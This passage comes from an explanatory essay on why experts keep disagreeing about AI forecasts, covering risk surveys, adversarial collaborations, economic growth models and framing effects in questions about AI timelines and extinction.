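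The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics were more interested in whether lethal technologies would appear and whether AI systems would demonstrably seek power in harmful ways. An answer that satisfied one group would often not change the other's view. The widely discussed near-term economic effects of AI were not a strong crux for either group.

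The researchers found substantial evidence for the third explanation, different expectations about the distant future. The groups agreed that AI would probably surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the median year in which they expected AI to replace humans as the main force determining the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

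The medians were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics, when the question covered a thousand years and a wider range of harms, including a halving of the population and very low well-being. The concerned group expected the harm mostly before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period. The same 22 people therefore disagreed extremely on one wording of the question and mildly on another. The closer medians do not make the longer-term question easy to answer, because people can reach similar numbers from very different models, and many of these participants said they had little confidence in long-term forecasts.

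Finally, the disagreement often stemmed from general views of the world. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that when a more intelligent species arrives, as humans did, less intelligent ones have often gone extinct. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics thought a poor guide to the future. These differences correspond closely to the different priors and models that can keep Aumann's theorem from applying.

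Rosenberg and colleagues chose people who disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap between them doesn't show how much experts in general disagree. The small change in the gap is more informative, but people with extreme views may be less likely than most to change their minds, and the study had only 22 participants.

For some decisions, the remaining disagreement hardly matters. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity calls for the same policy as a 25% chance. In the 2022 tournament, participants divided an imaginary extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers among risks. Both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. The disagreement would matter far more to a government deciding whether to accept large economic losses to slow AI down.

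### A year of fast progress

New evidence can resolve disagreements that argument does not. LEAP offers a way to check this because its members answer some questions more than once. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, they forecast how important AI would be to society by 2040, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 on the scale is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Members gave a probability to each level, and FRI used these probabilities to calculate each person's average level.

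The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. About 74% stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised it and 11% lowered it by more than a point. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

METR estimates the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete with 80% success, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. When the second survey opened on 20 April, the estimate was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos. Most of the increase that experts expected over eight months had arrived in less than three weeks,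 probably too late to affect many answers.

The 74% figure makes opinions look more fixed than they were. One point on this scale is the difference between credit cards and electricity, so a person could change their mind substantially and still be counted as unchanged. A stable forecast also doesn't show that someone ignored the evidence, because a person who had expected rapid progress had no reason to change their forecast when it came.

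Stable forecasts also don't quite amount to lasting disagreement. The gap between the two groups' means fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17, because the superforecasters moved further. The share of experts who thought level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Both changes suggest some convergence, though almost half of the experts still favoured a different level. The people who moved by more than a point went in both directions. They may have interpreted the same nine months of news through different mental models, or some may have given slightly random answers each time. FRI could estimate how much of the movement is random by asking the same people the question twice within a week.

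### Disputes about facts and disputes about values

Some disagreements last because they are not about facts. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries with the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Anonymity makes people less likely to agree out of respect for a famous colleague. The study ran three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. The experts considered 24 risks from AI, and for most questions each rated only the risks they knew about.

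The experts rated how vulnerable different groups are to each risk and how responsible each group is for dealing with it. Saeri and colleagues reported consensus only when at least 90% of ratings were within one point of the median. The experts reached consensus in 81% of cases where the median was "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable".

The researchers regard the remaining disagreement about vulnerability as largely factual, since better evidence could in principle show who is exposed to a risk. They regard the disagreement about responsibility as largely a matter of values. For example, experts differed over how responsible the companies that supply computing power and data should be for harms caused by interactions between AI systems. The answer depends partly on how much blame people attach to distant causes, which more data about AI would not settle.

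Disagreements about responsibility can mix facts and values. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, ability to act and causal influence, and the last two are at least partly factual. Commenting on discrimination by AI, one expert compared general-purpose AI to a knife, arguing that if manufacturers had to answer for knife crime, they would make only blunt knives. Another argued that infrastructure companies decide which models and checking tools are available, and at what price. Investigating the second claim could still leave open who ought to be held responsible.

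An analyst who finds lasting disagreement about responsibility should separate the factual questions from the question of values. Disagreement about whether a company could prevent a harm, and at what cost, can be a sign that the models or probabilities are in doubt. If people disagree only about whether the company should bear that cost, their disagreement gives no reason to distrust a forecast.

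The experts estimated severity by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. Their central estimates clustered around "substantial", which for physical harm means between 1 and 99 casualties, but they disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths. A survey of central estimates alone would have missed most of this disagreement.

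One disagreement in the Delphi study also persisted through three rounds of discussion because the question was flawed. One of the 24 risks was harm to AI systems, but the list of possible harms covered only people and institutions, so some experts rated harm to AI systems and others rated harm to humans. Saeri and colleagues left the results out of their main figures. They suggest that adversarial collaboration may resolve the genuine disagreements that the Delphi method did not. Rosenberg and colleagues' experience gives little hope that it will do so for catastrophic risks, though it may work better for questions about who is exposed to a familiar harm.

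### Stubbornness and vested interests

Critics can object that lasting disagreement reflects the experts more than the question, since people dislike admitting they were wrong, even on easy subjects. If stubborn experts in the invented example kept disagreeing on 30 of the 100 ordinary questions instead of 10, lasting disagreement would multiply the odds of deep uncertainty by only about 2.3, hardly more than a single survey does.

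Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The researchers think participants would more likely treat such a change as a sign of surprising new information than simply follow their friends, but could not separate the two explanations. However, participants could explain their opponents' arguments and named observations that would change their own forecasts. Most of the cruxes will have answers by 2030, and researchers can then check whether people revise their forecasts as they said they would. Someone who makes a new excuse instead of revising is probably being stubborn.

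Vested interests can keep a dispute alive even when the evidence is good. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, describes a December 1953 meeting at which American cigarette executives decided to ask for more research rather than directly attack the scientific findings about smoking. An analyst who asked only whether disagreement persisted might have classed the dangers of smoking as deeply uncertain, even though the companies were prolonging the doubt for their own benefit. A committee that included a cigarette executive might never have agreed on a probability, but a neutral expert could still have provided a usable one.

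Kayser-Bril argues that large AI companies instead fill public debate with possible future risks. A *Nature* editorial made a similar charge, claiming that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. *Big bang, low bar* criticises the editorial for dismissing the concerns of leading scientists, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, without comparable expertise on the other side. A company may also profit from a correct forecast, so evidence about motives cannot settle how large the risk is.

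The companies' interests poorly explain the disagreement in these studies. Nine of the eleven sceptics in the adversarial collaboration were superforecasters. In the Delphi study, only 4% of the experts who named their type of employer worked for a leading AI company. People outside the companies also have funding and reputations to protect, and some of the concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration came through the organisation that paid for it. Analysts can test for such influences by measuring how far forecasts converge among people with nothing to gain from either answer. If those people remain as far apart as everyone else, vested interests are unlikely to be the main cause.

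## When formal models disagree

The sceptics and the concerned group in the 2023 adversarial collaboration could summarise each other's views, but they could not change one assumption, keep the rest and calculate how the forecast would move. A critic can do this with a formal model, because its assumptions are written out as equations and numbers. *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, an interactive page from the AI company Anthropic, lets readers try it with a model of the American economy. They enter how capable they expect AI to become and how widely they expect people to use it, and the page shows the economy the model predicts for 2030.

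Two models can disagree because they use different inputs (parametric uncertainty) or different equations (structural uncertainty). To find out which, an analyst gives both models the same inputs. If the gap between their answers closes, the disagreement was parametric, and any gap that remains is structural. Better measurement can reduce parametric disagreement, but models with different equations can still disagree even when every input is measured perfectly. Disagreement that remains when models use the same inputs is therefore a stronger sign of deep uncertainty.

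### One formula, two forecasts

In work he first circulated in 2024, Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimated how much AI will raise total factor productivity (TFP), which is how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. As long as AI works by making individual tasks cheaper, he argues, the gain for the whole economy is roughly the share of tasks affected times the average cost saving. Each of these is the product of two other numbers, so the full formula has four inputs:

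The gain in total factor productivity is the product of four factors: the share of tasks exposed to AI, the share of those tasks that firms can profitably automate, the saving in labour costs, and labour's share of the value produced.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into Acemoglu's formula and got an answer ten times as large as his. The table shows both sets of inputs as listed in MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. The last column shows how Acemoglu's gain of 0.66% over ten years changes as their inputs replace his one after another, from the top row down.

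| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year gain after replacing this input too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Exposed tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 4.3% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 6.4% |
| Labour's share of value | 53.5% | 57% | 6.8% |

Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66% works out to about 0.07 percentage points a year, and Aghion and Bunel's 6.8% to about 0.68. The gap disappears when both use the same four input values, so by the test this disagreement is entirely parametric.

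The exposure figure matters most, because it triples the result on its own. Acemoglu's 20% matches a task-by-task study of where AI could save a lot of time. Aghion and Bunel's 60% comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require. The next input is based on an estimate that, at current prices, American firms could profitably automate 23% of the tasks suited to computer vision. Aghion and Bunel object that using this figure means assuming AI will get no cheaper for a decade. They calculate that the share rises to about 50% if computing costs fall by 22% a year. For the saving in labour costs, Acemoglu averaged two experiments with AI assistants, and Aghion and Bunel added a third, in which programmers gained 56%. Acemoglu had left it out because the task was too narrow.

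Some of these numbers contain assumptions about the world. Keeping the 23% fixed is a claim about technological progress, and counting tasks instead of abilities is a conceptual choice that more data would not settle. Parametric uncertainty alone can also be deep under Lempert and colleagues' definition, which covers cases where people cannot agree on the probabilities of a model's parameters. Aghion and Bunel got 0.07 points a year with the lowest published value for each input and 1.24 with the highest. They offer 0.68 as a baseline, but someone who prefers the task-by-task studies has no reason to accept it.

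They also made an estimate from past technologies, without the formula. Labour productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points in Europe when factories reorganised around electricity in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points in the United States during the digital boom that began in the mid-1990s. If AI has a similar effect, it will raise annual productivity growth by between 0.8 and 1.3 points over the next decade.

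The newest use of this approach produces an even wider range within a single model. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a modest, a substantial and an extreme path for AI up to 2030. The MIT Stone Center converts the results into TFP gains of 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 points a year. In the extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, when the economy is growing at 15% a year. The 2.10 figure for that scenario is the average annual rise in productivity over six years, while the 15% is the growth of total output at the end of them. An analyst who compared one paper's productivity figure with another's output figure could easily see a conflict between models that does not exist.

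### When AI does the research

Acemoglu's formula limits how much AI can raise productivity. If AI could do every task, every firm found it profitable, and labour costs fell to zero, a labour share of 57% would give a productivity gain of 57% over ten years, or about 4.6% a year, and then the gain would stop. The formula is an approximation for small changes, so it is unsuited to an economy like that. Aghion and Bunel's estimates leave out AI's effect on the production of new ideas. If AI can make the discoveries that improve technology, including AI itself, growth may become self-reinforcing, and no choice of the formula's four inputs can represent this.

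Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review they revised in September 2025, explain the feedback with a standard model of research:

growth rate of technology = c × R^λ ÷ A^β

Here c is a constant, R is the amount of research effort and A is the level of technology. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. As long as people do the research, progress continues in the long run only if the number of researchers keeps growing.

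Machines that do research change this, because better technology makes the economy richer and a richer economy can build more such machines. With a fixed population, research effort then grows in step with A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ − β). Suppose technology initially grows at 2% a year. If λ − β is −0.5, growth slows to 1% by the time technology is four times as advanced. If the two exponents are equal, growth stays at 2%. If λ − β is +0.5, growth reaches 4% by the time technology has quadrupled, and the equation gives infinite output after 100 years, which economists call a singularity. Nobody expects infinite output, so a singularity in a model means that growth accelerates until something the model leaves out stops it.

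For the economy as a whole, Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that λ is about a third of β, which means automated research alone would not even sustain steady growth. Another estimate, which accounts for average researcher ability falling as more people enter the field, puts the ratio at three fifths. The ratio may be about 5 for computer chips and seems to be above 1 for software. Those two figures would imply explosive growth if chips or software improved through their own research alone, but both industries also benefit from advances made elsewhere. AI research may also need data that only real economic activity can generate, in which case millions of automated researchers would eventually have to wait for the rest of the economy.

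Other models of research limit how fast growth can get. In some, experiments have to follow one another, so extra researchers bring growth closer to a maximum rate but never past it. In others, companies invest in an invention because they expect to profit from it until a better one appears. If inventions came too quickly, companies would have no time to profit and would stop investing. Even with the same number of automated researchers, the results of these models still differ from those of the explosive ones, so the disagreement comes from the models' structure.

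*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews the arguments over whether AI could make the economy grow about ten times as fast as it does today. According to Karger and colleagues, Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50%, provided that someone develops AI able to replace human labour broadly. That figure is a judgment about many arguments, including possible obstacles from regulation and physical limits, and not the output of any single model.

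Models published in 2026 have not narrowed the range. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), discoveries in one industry speed up research in others, and higher output pays for more research. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), runaway growth occurs because automation produces data that makes further automation possible. More data and more capital together make output unlimited in finite time in that model, but neither is enough alone.

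*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) also models the automation of both production and research, yet its projected output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would be without any acceleration, and only 19% higher in 2060. The model divides the economy into tasks that all have to be done, so the tasks that people still do slowly, called weak links, hold back the rest. The figures are provisional, partly because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate how much of each industry had been automated at various dates.

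These models differ less than their headline numbers do. Jones and Tonetti also find that growth speeds up, reaching at least 5% a year in every scenario they consider. Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks exist but find that they do not prevent a singularity if tasks are automated fast enough. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from how quickly each team expects machines to take over tasks. Jones and Tonetti based their answer on the history of American industry, while Davidson and colleagues used trends in AI progress. Running both models with the same automation schedule would show how much of the gap comes from this difference in assumptions.

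### How one elasticity changes the answer

Whether weak links hold an economy back depends on its elasticity of substitution, a number that measures how easily one input can take the place of another. The simplest case has two inputs, automated work K and human labour L, with equal weights:

output = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity is σ (sigma), and ρ (rho) expresses it in the form the equation uses. Labour stays at 1 while K rises from 1 to 100. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, and output is 1 ÷ (0.5/100 + 0.5), or about 1.98. If σ is 2, ρ is 0.5. The square root of 100 is 10, so output is (0.5 × 10 + 0.5)², or 30.25. The same increase in K nearly doubles output in the first case and multiplies it by about 30 in the second.

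| Automated input | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 1.048 | 1.049 | 1.049 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10.00 | 30.25 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100.00 | 2,550.25 |

If the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour is 0.5, output can never exceed 2 however many machines there are, because the fixed amount of labour becomes the bottleneck. At 1 or above, there is no ceiling. A dispute about the elasticity looks parametric, even though moving it from 0.5 to 2 makes the kind of change people usually expect from new equations. An analyst should treat values below 1 and values above 1 as different models, and not average them into a single elasticity near 1 that neither side believes.

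### Why past data may not reveal the elasticity

When the automated input rises by a tenth, the three economies in the table differ by less than 0.2% in output, a difference that ordinary errors in economic statistics could hide. Economists can learn more from how income divides between machines and workers. After the same rise, the machines' share of income falls from 50% to 47.6% if the elasticity is 0.5, and rises to 51.2% if it is 2.

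This method works only if economists know how productive the workers are. Suppose better tools and training raised workers' effective labour by 10% as well. Output would then grow by 10% and each side would keep 50% of income, whatever the elasticity. Industrial economies have looked much like this for two centuries, with fairly steady growth and a fairly steady labour share. Trammell and Korinek note that economists cannot directly observe how much of technological progress makes labour more productive, so models with different implications for an automated future can fit the same record.

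Most estimates nevertheless put the elasticity between capital and labour at 1 or below, and one 2025 estimate that Jones and Tonetti cite is about 0.4 to 0.5. If those estimates still hold in 2050, the ceiling applies. But the estimates describe machines that need people to operate them, repair them and do the remaining work. A machine that could do all of this would be a much closer substitute for labour, and no historical dataset contains one. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) also raises the possibility that the elasticity is not stable.

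The research equation has the same weakness. Economists can estimate the ratio of λ to β from past data but, according to Trammell and Korinek, cannot tell whether both are high or both are close to zero. If both are close to zero, adding researchers barely speeds up progress, and automating research would make little difference.

Even decades of new data may not show which model is right. Jones and Tonetti simulated three futures. In one, machines take over every task and income becomes infinite in finite time. In another, people keep a small set of tasks forever, and growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve at them. The third lies in between. Output per person is very similar in all three for the next 75 years, so the choice among them hardly affects a forecast for 2050 but makes one for 2150 deeply uncertain. Differences in structure are thus a sign of deep uncertainty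 only for questions on which the models give different answers. The similarity also holds only among these three versions of one model, and Davidson and colleagues' simulation gives very different results long before 2100.

### Models that agree because they are related

Agreement among models can be as misleading as conflict. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), from the United Nations body that reviews climate science, advises that structural uncertainty shrinks when models using different methods converge on a result. This holds only if the models really are different, and climate models often are not. Research groups borrow whole components from one another, such as the code for the ocean or the atmosphere. Norway's main climate model, for instance, was developed from an American one. If the borrowed code contains an error, both models have it, and their agreement partly reflects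 the shared mistake.

A simple formula shows how much evidence related models provide. If n models have errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two models' errors is r, then averaging them is as informative as averaging

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent models. Twenty models with uncorrelated errors are worth twenty. If the correlation is 0.5, they are worth 20 ÷ 10.5, or about 1.9, and adding a thousand more would never bring the total to more than two. In practice, researchers can rarely measure r for a forecast of the distant future, because they have not yet seen the errors.

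Many growth models of AI are also closely related. Many use a framework that Acemoglu developed with Pascual Restrepo, in which an economy consists of tasks that either people or machines perform. Anton Korinek co-wrote the review with Trammell, the singularity paper with Davidson, and the scenarios with colleagues including Charles Jones, who also wrote the paper on weak links with Tonetti. A count of papers therefore overstates the number of independent attempts. Sharing an author doesn't make two models wrong, or even similar, since Korinek's papers range from modest growth to a singularity.

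Acemoglu forecasts, as do Aghion and Bunel, that AI will add less than about 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Their agreement is weak evidence against explosive growth, because both forecasts cover AI's use in production and leave out its use in research. Both also rely on the same two experiments to estimate AI's cost savings, so both are too high if workers in those experiments gained more than workers in general will.

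An analyst can check what the models share by listing each one's authors, data, code and borrowed equations, then changing a shared part to see whether the models still agree. Comparing their results with those of a method that shares none of these is a better test. Aghion and Bunel's comparison of AI with electricity and computers uses no estimates of tasks or cost savings, and its range of 0.8 to 1.3 points is fairly close to their other estimate of 0.68. This gives their forecast some support, although the same two people chose both the historical parallels and the baseline inputs.

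### Building a set of models and removing some

When analysts can't trust any single model, they can work with a set of models. Kwakkel's *Managing deep uncertainty* describes how to build one. The analyst lists what is uncertain about the system, generates a model for each plausible combination of assumptions, and uses the available data and knowledge to narrow the set. Each model shows how the system would behave if that model's assumptions were true. The analyst then searches the set for the assumptions, alone or in combination, that most affect the outcomes people care about.

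For AI and growth, a small set of twelve models could combine an elasticity below or above 1, research by people or by AI, and slow, medium or fast automation. All twelve should forecast the same quantity for the same year and share every input that is not being tested. If switching from human to automated research changed forecast growth in 2045 by ten points, while varying the speed of automation changed it by one, the dispute over whether people or AI will do the research would deserve most of the attention.

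The share of models that give a result is not its probability. If nine of the twelve showed growth below 5%, that would not make such growth 75% likely, because anyone could change the fraction by adding more variants of a favourite model. The IPCC faced this problem when it reported that the world would warm by 1.4 to 5.8°C over a century and attached no probabilities. Critics warned that readers would pick a scenario arbitrarily or treat them all as equally likely. Two teams then calculated 90% ranges of 1.1 to 4.5°C and 1.7 to 4.9°C. The report's lead authors replied unanimously that no method of assigning probabilities to a hundred-year climate forecast was widely enough accepted.

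A set of scenarios can also be too narrow. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (Adrian, Luciani and colleagues, 2026) develops a check for the scenarios that central banks use. The method weights the scenarios to match a separate forecast distribution, called the reference distribution, as closely as possible. If no weights come close, the scenarios have left something out. The Federal Reserve's scenarios from December 2007, just before the financial crisis, covered the risk of a severe downturn poorly, and their weights changed sharply with the choice of reference distribution. The scenarios from December 2018 came much closer to covering the risks. The check needs a reference distribution that people trust, and economists' forecasts for an economy with highly capable AI are too far apart to provide one.

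It is fair to discard a model that conflicts with evidence that bears on the question. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) comes close to an example. It places several rival production functions inside one general equation and varies the elasticity between labour and automation. Its conclusions about wages and fertility reverse only in the version that treats machines as perfect substitutes for workers, which requires an elasticity far above existing estimates. Someone forecasting the effects of today's automation can reasonably set that version aside. The same argument fails for a question about AI that can do everything people do, because such AI would itself raise the elasticity.

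Current productivity figures cannot rule out models of explosive growth either. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find that AI's effect on American productivity appears small so far, and that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. This would count heavily against a model in which productivity should already have jumped, but a model in which growth accelerates only after AI takes over research also implies a small effect today.

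A model that is unsuitable for one question may still be useful for another. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* assumes that the economy always produces as much as it can, which rules out a recession caused by mass layoffs. It also takes the speed of automation as given. Its model therefore can't be used to estimate the risk of a recession or when machines will take over office work, but it can be used to study who would own the wealth if they did.

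An extreme answer is not a reason to drop a model, because the dispute may be about whether something extreme will happen. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect AI's capabilities to keep rising explosively but argue that economic forces will delay the effect on output. They consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4% to 5% as a reasonable baseline. They take no position on 2080 or 2100. If they are right, the explosive models deserve very little weight in forecasts for 2035, but forecasts for 2080 still have to include them.

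## When the answer changes with the wording of the question

Most forecasts about AI are people's judgments, so a critic has no equations to inspect but can ask for the same judgment in two ways. Someone who already has a belief about a quantity should give the same answer to two equivalent wordings, just as a person who knows their height will give the same height in centimetres and in inches. Someone with no belief has to construct an answer from cues such as the numbers in the question, the examples before it or the scale for the reply, so changing those cues changes the answer. Researchers call this a framing effect.

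A large framing effect matters most when the respondents are the best-informed people available. Members of the public may not know how often aircraft engines fail, and their guesses may vary widely with the wording of the question, but an airline's engineers can look up the rate. If specialists' answers to a question also vary widely with its wording, there may be no usable probability.

### The split-sample test

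Researchers usually look for framing effects with a split-sample test, which works like this:

1. They write two wordings that must have the same answer, or whose answers must come in a known order. The chance that something happens by 2050, for example, cannot be higher than the chance that it happens by 2100.
2. They assign each respondent to one wording at random. With enough people, both groups then contain nearly the same mix of opinions.
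3. They show each respondent only that wording, because people who see both may adjust their answers to match.
4. They compare the two groups' typical answers and calculate how often chance alone would produce such a large gap. One method is to pool the answers, deal them into two random groups thousands of times, and count how often the gap is as big.
5. They judge whether the gap is large enough to matter, since with thousands of respondents even a trivial gap can be statistically clear.

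The test compares groups, so it can't show which individuals would have answered differently. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) can, because it compares each person's answers to the same question in two formats. Its 1,147 participants took several surveys, and they answered some of the forecasting questions in one format in the first survey and in the other format in the last. The delay makes it harder for people to remember and repeat their first answer, but their opinions may change in the meantime.

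### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

The best-known framing effect in AI forecasting comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, run by the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted. Some forecast when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while others forecast the same for every occupation. Both wordings covered what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

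Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each set and averaged the curves. The table shows when the average reached 50% in the three surveys that used these questions.

| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

Replacing "tasks" with "occupations" in the question moved the forecast by 69 years, while the forecast for tasks moved by 14 years between 2016 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The forecasts gave a 10% chance by 2027 for tasks and by 2037 for occupations, a gap of only 10 years, so the wording matters less to someone preparing for the earliest plausible date than to someone who needs a central estimate.

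An occupation seems to be a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues call the gap between the task and occupation forecasts surprising and say they do not know what causes it. They mention two differences between the sets of questions. Only the people forecasting tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Only the people forecasting occupations first made forecasts for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. The preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), which has the same title, suggests two more explanations. People may think of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks, or they may consider an occupation automated only when employers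 have adopted the machines.

The survey contains some evidence against the idea about physical work. When people named one of the last occupations to be automatable, they most often chose one in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77). Among the top five categories, only healthcare (56) has many jobs in which physical skill is plainly central. Disruption to science could explain a gap this large only if many respondents thought it both likely and long-lasting.

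It is more plausible that people confused capability with adoption, because professional readers have made the same mistake. Sarma and colleagues describe the forecast for occupations as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the question told people to ignore adoption. The effect of naming a difficult occupation first is easy to test by leaving that step out for a random half of the group.

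Grace and colleagues made a third estimate by asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered since they joined it, then projecting that rate forward. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for all tasks and far from the 93 for all occupations. This somewhat supports the earlier date, though each projection covers only one field and ignores any acceleration.

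AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers about tasks and occupations. The combined curve is suitably wide, but its midpoint is hard to interpret unless both groups of respondents were forecasting the same event. If one group was forecasting adoption, the midpoint doesn't estimate when any particular event will happen.

The 2023 dates are now mainly of historical interest. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the group repeated the survey in 2024 but had not published the results when the 2023 paper came out in a journal in October 2025. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 round as the latest large survey of its kind.

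### Choosing the year or choosing the probability

Grace and colleagues also varied the format of the question. Half of the respondents received fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and said how many years it would take to reach each one. The other half received fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and gave a probability for each.

The first group's forecast for machines that can do every task reached 50% after 17 years, and the second group's after 34. These forecasts conflict because a 50% chance within 17 years implies at least a 50% chance within 20, and the second group's forecast was still below 50% at 20 years.

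The researchers gave the two formats equal weight because they did not know which was more accurate. The combined forecast of 2047 therefore lies between about 2040 from one format and about 2057 from the other. Comparisons over time are more reliable, as long as the formats stay the same. Even the later of the two forecasts was 34 years away, compared with 37 years for the combined forecast in the 2022 survey, so AI researchers did come to expect faster progress.

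Asking about fixed periods also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022, and for the survey's milestones in general. This suggests that the cause has little to do with human-level AI. People may treat the periods they are shown as a hint about what is reasonable. If the longest is 50 years, someone may hesitate to put nearly all of their probability in the first 20.

### Four questions about extinction

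The researchers' answers about the risk of extinction varied much less. Each respondent received one of three wordings of a question about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Everyone also received a broader question about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task.

| What respondents gave a probability for | Share who answered at least 10% |
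|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 41% |
| The long-run effect is extremely bad, for example extinction | 38% |

One wording asked for the probability that AI causes extinction, and a second asked for the probability that losing control of AI does. The second probability cannot be higher than the first, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. Yet the second wording drew slightly higher answers. This is weak evidence of a framing effect, because with these sample sizes, random assignment alone would produce a four-point gap about one time in ten. The median was 10% for the second wording and 5% for the others, which exaggerates the difference. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share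 answering at least 10% passes one half.

AI Impacts concludes that a median of at least 5% is robust to the wording. That is fair for these four wordings, but all of them asked for percentages. If people choose 5% because it is a natural way to write "unlikely but worth worrying about", they would do so under all four wordings. Respondents who had discussed the social impact of such machines a few times at most also gave a median of 5%. AI Impacts reasonably cites this as evidence that worried people did not dominate the sample. But since people who had hardly considered the subject gave the same figure as everyone else, 5% may also be a default answer. People can therefore give stable answers without holding a belief, especially when they have often heard or repeated the number.

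### From 5% to one in 15 million

An FRI survey of the public suggests that asking for probabilities in a form other than percentages could greatly change people's answers. As part of its work on the 2022 persuasion tournament, FRI asked 912 college graduates for the probability that humanity goes extinct by 2100, from any cause. Their median answer was 5%. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, FRI first gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median was about 1 in 15 million.

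When asked for a percentage, the public put the chance of human extinction at about 5%, close to the 6% median among the tournament's experts. When asked for odds, the public put it at about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. That second estimate is also about 150,000 times lower than the superforecasters' 1%, and fifty times lower than the chance of one person being killed by lightning.

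The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) changed both the answer format and the examples, so the result does not show which of them mattered. In the comments on FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader thought that odds alone would lower the answers, because people mostly see odds used for rare events such as lottery wins. Another suspected the examples, and proposed giving one group percentages with examples of rare events and another group odds with examples of common ones, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. Adding the two remaining combinations would let researchers measure each effect separately.

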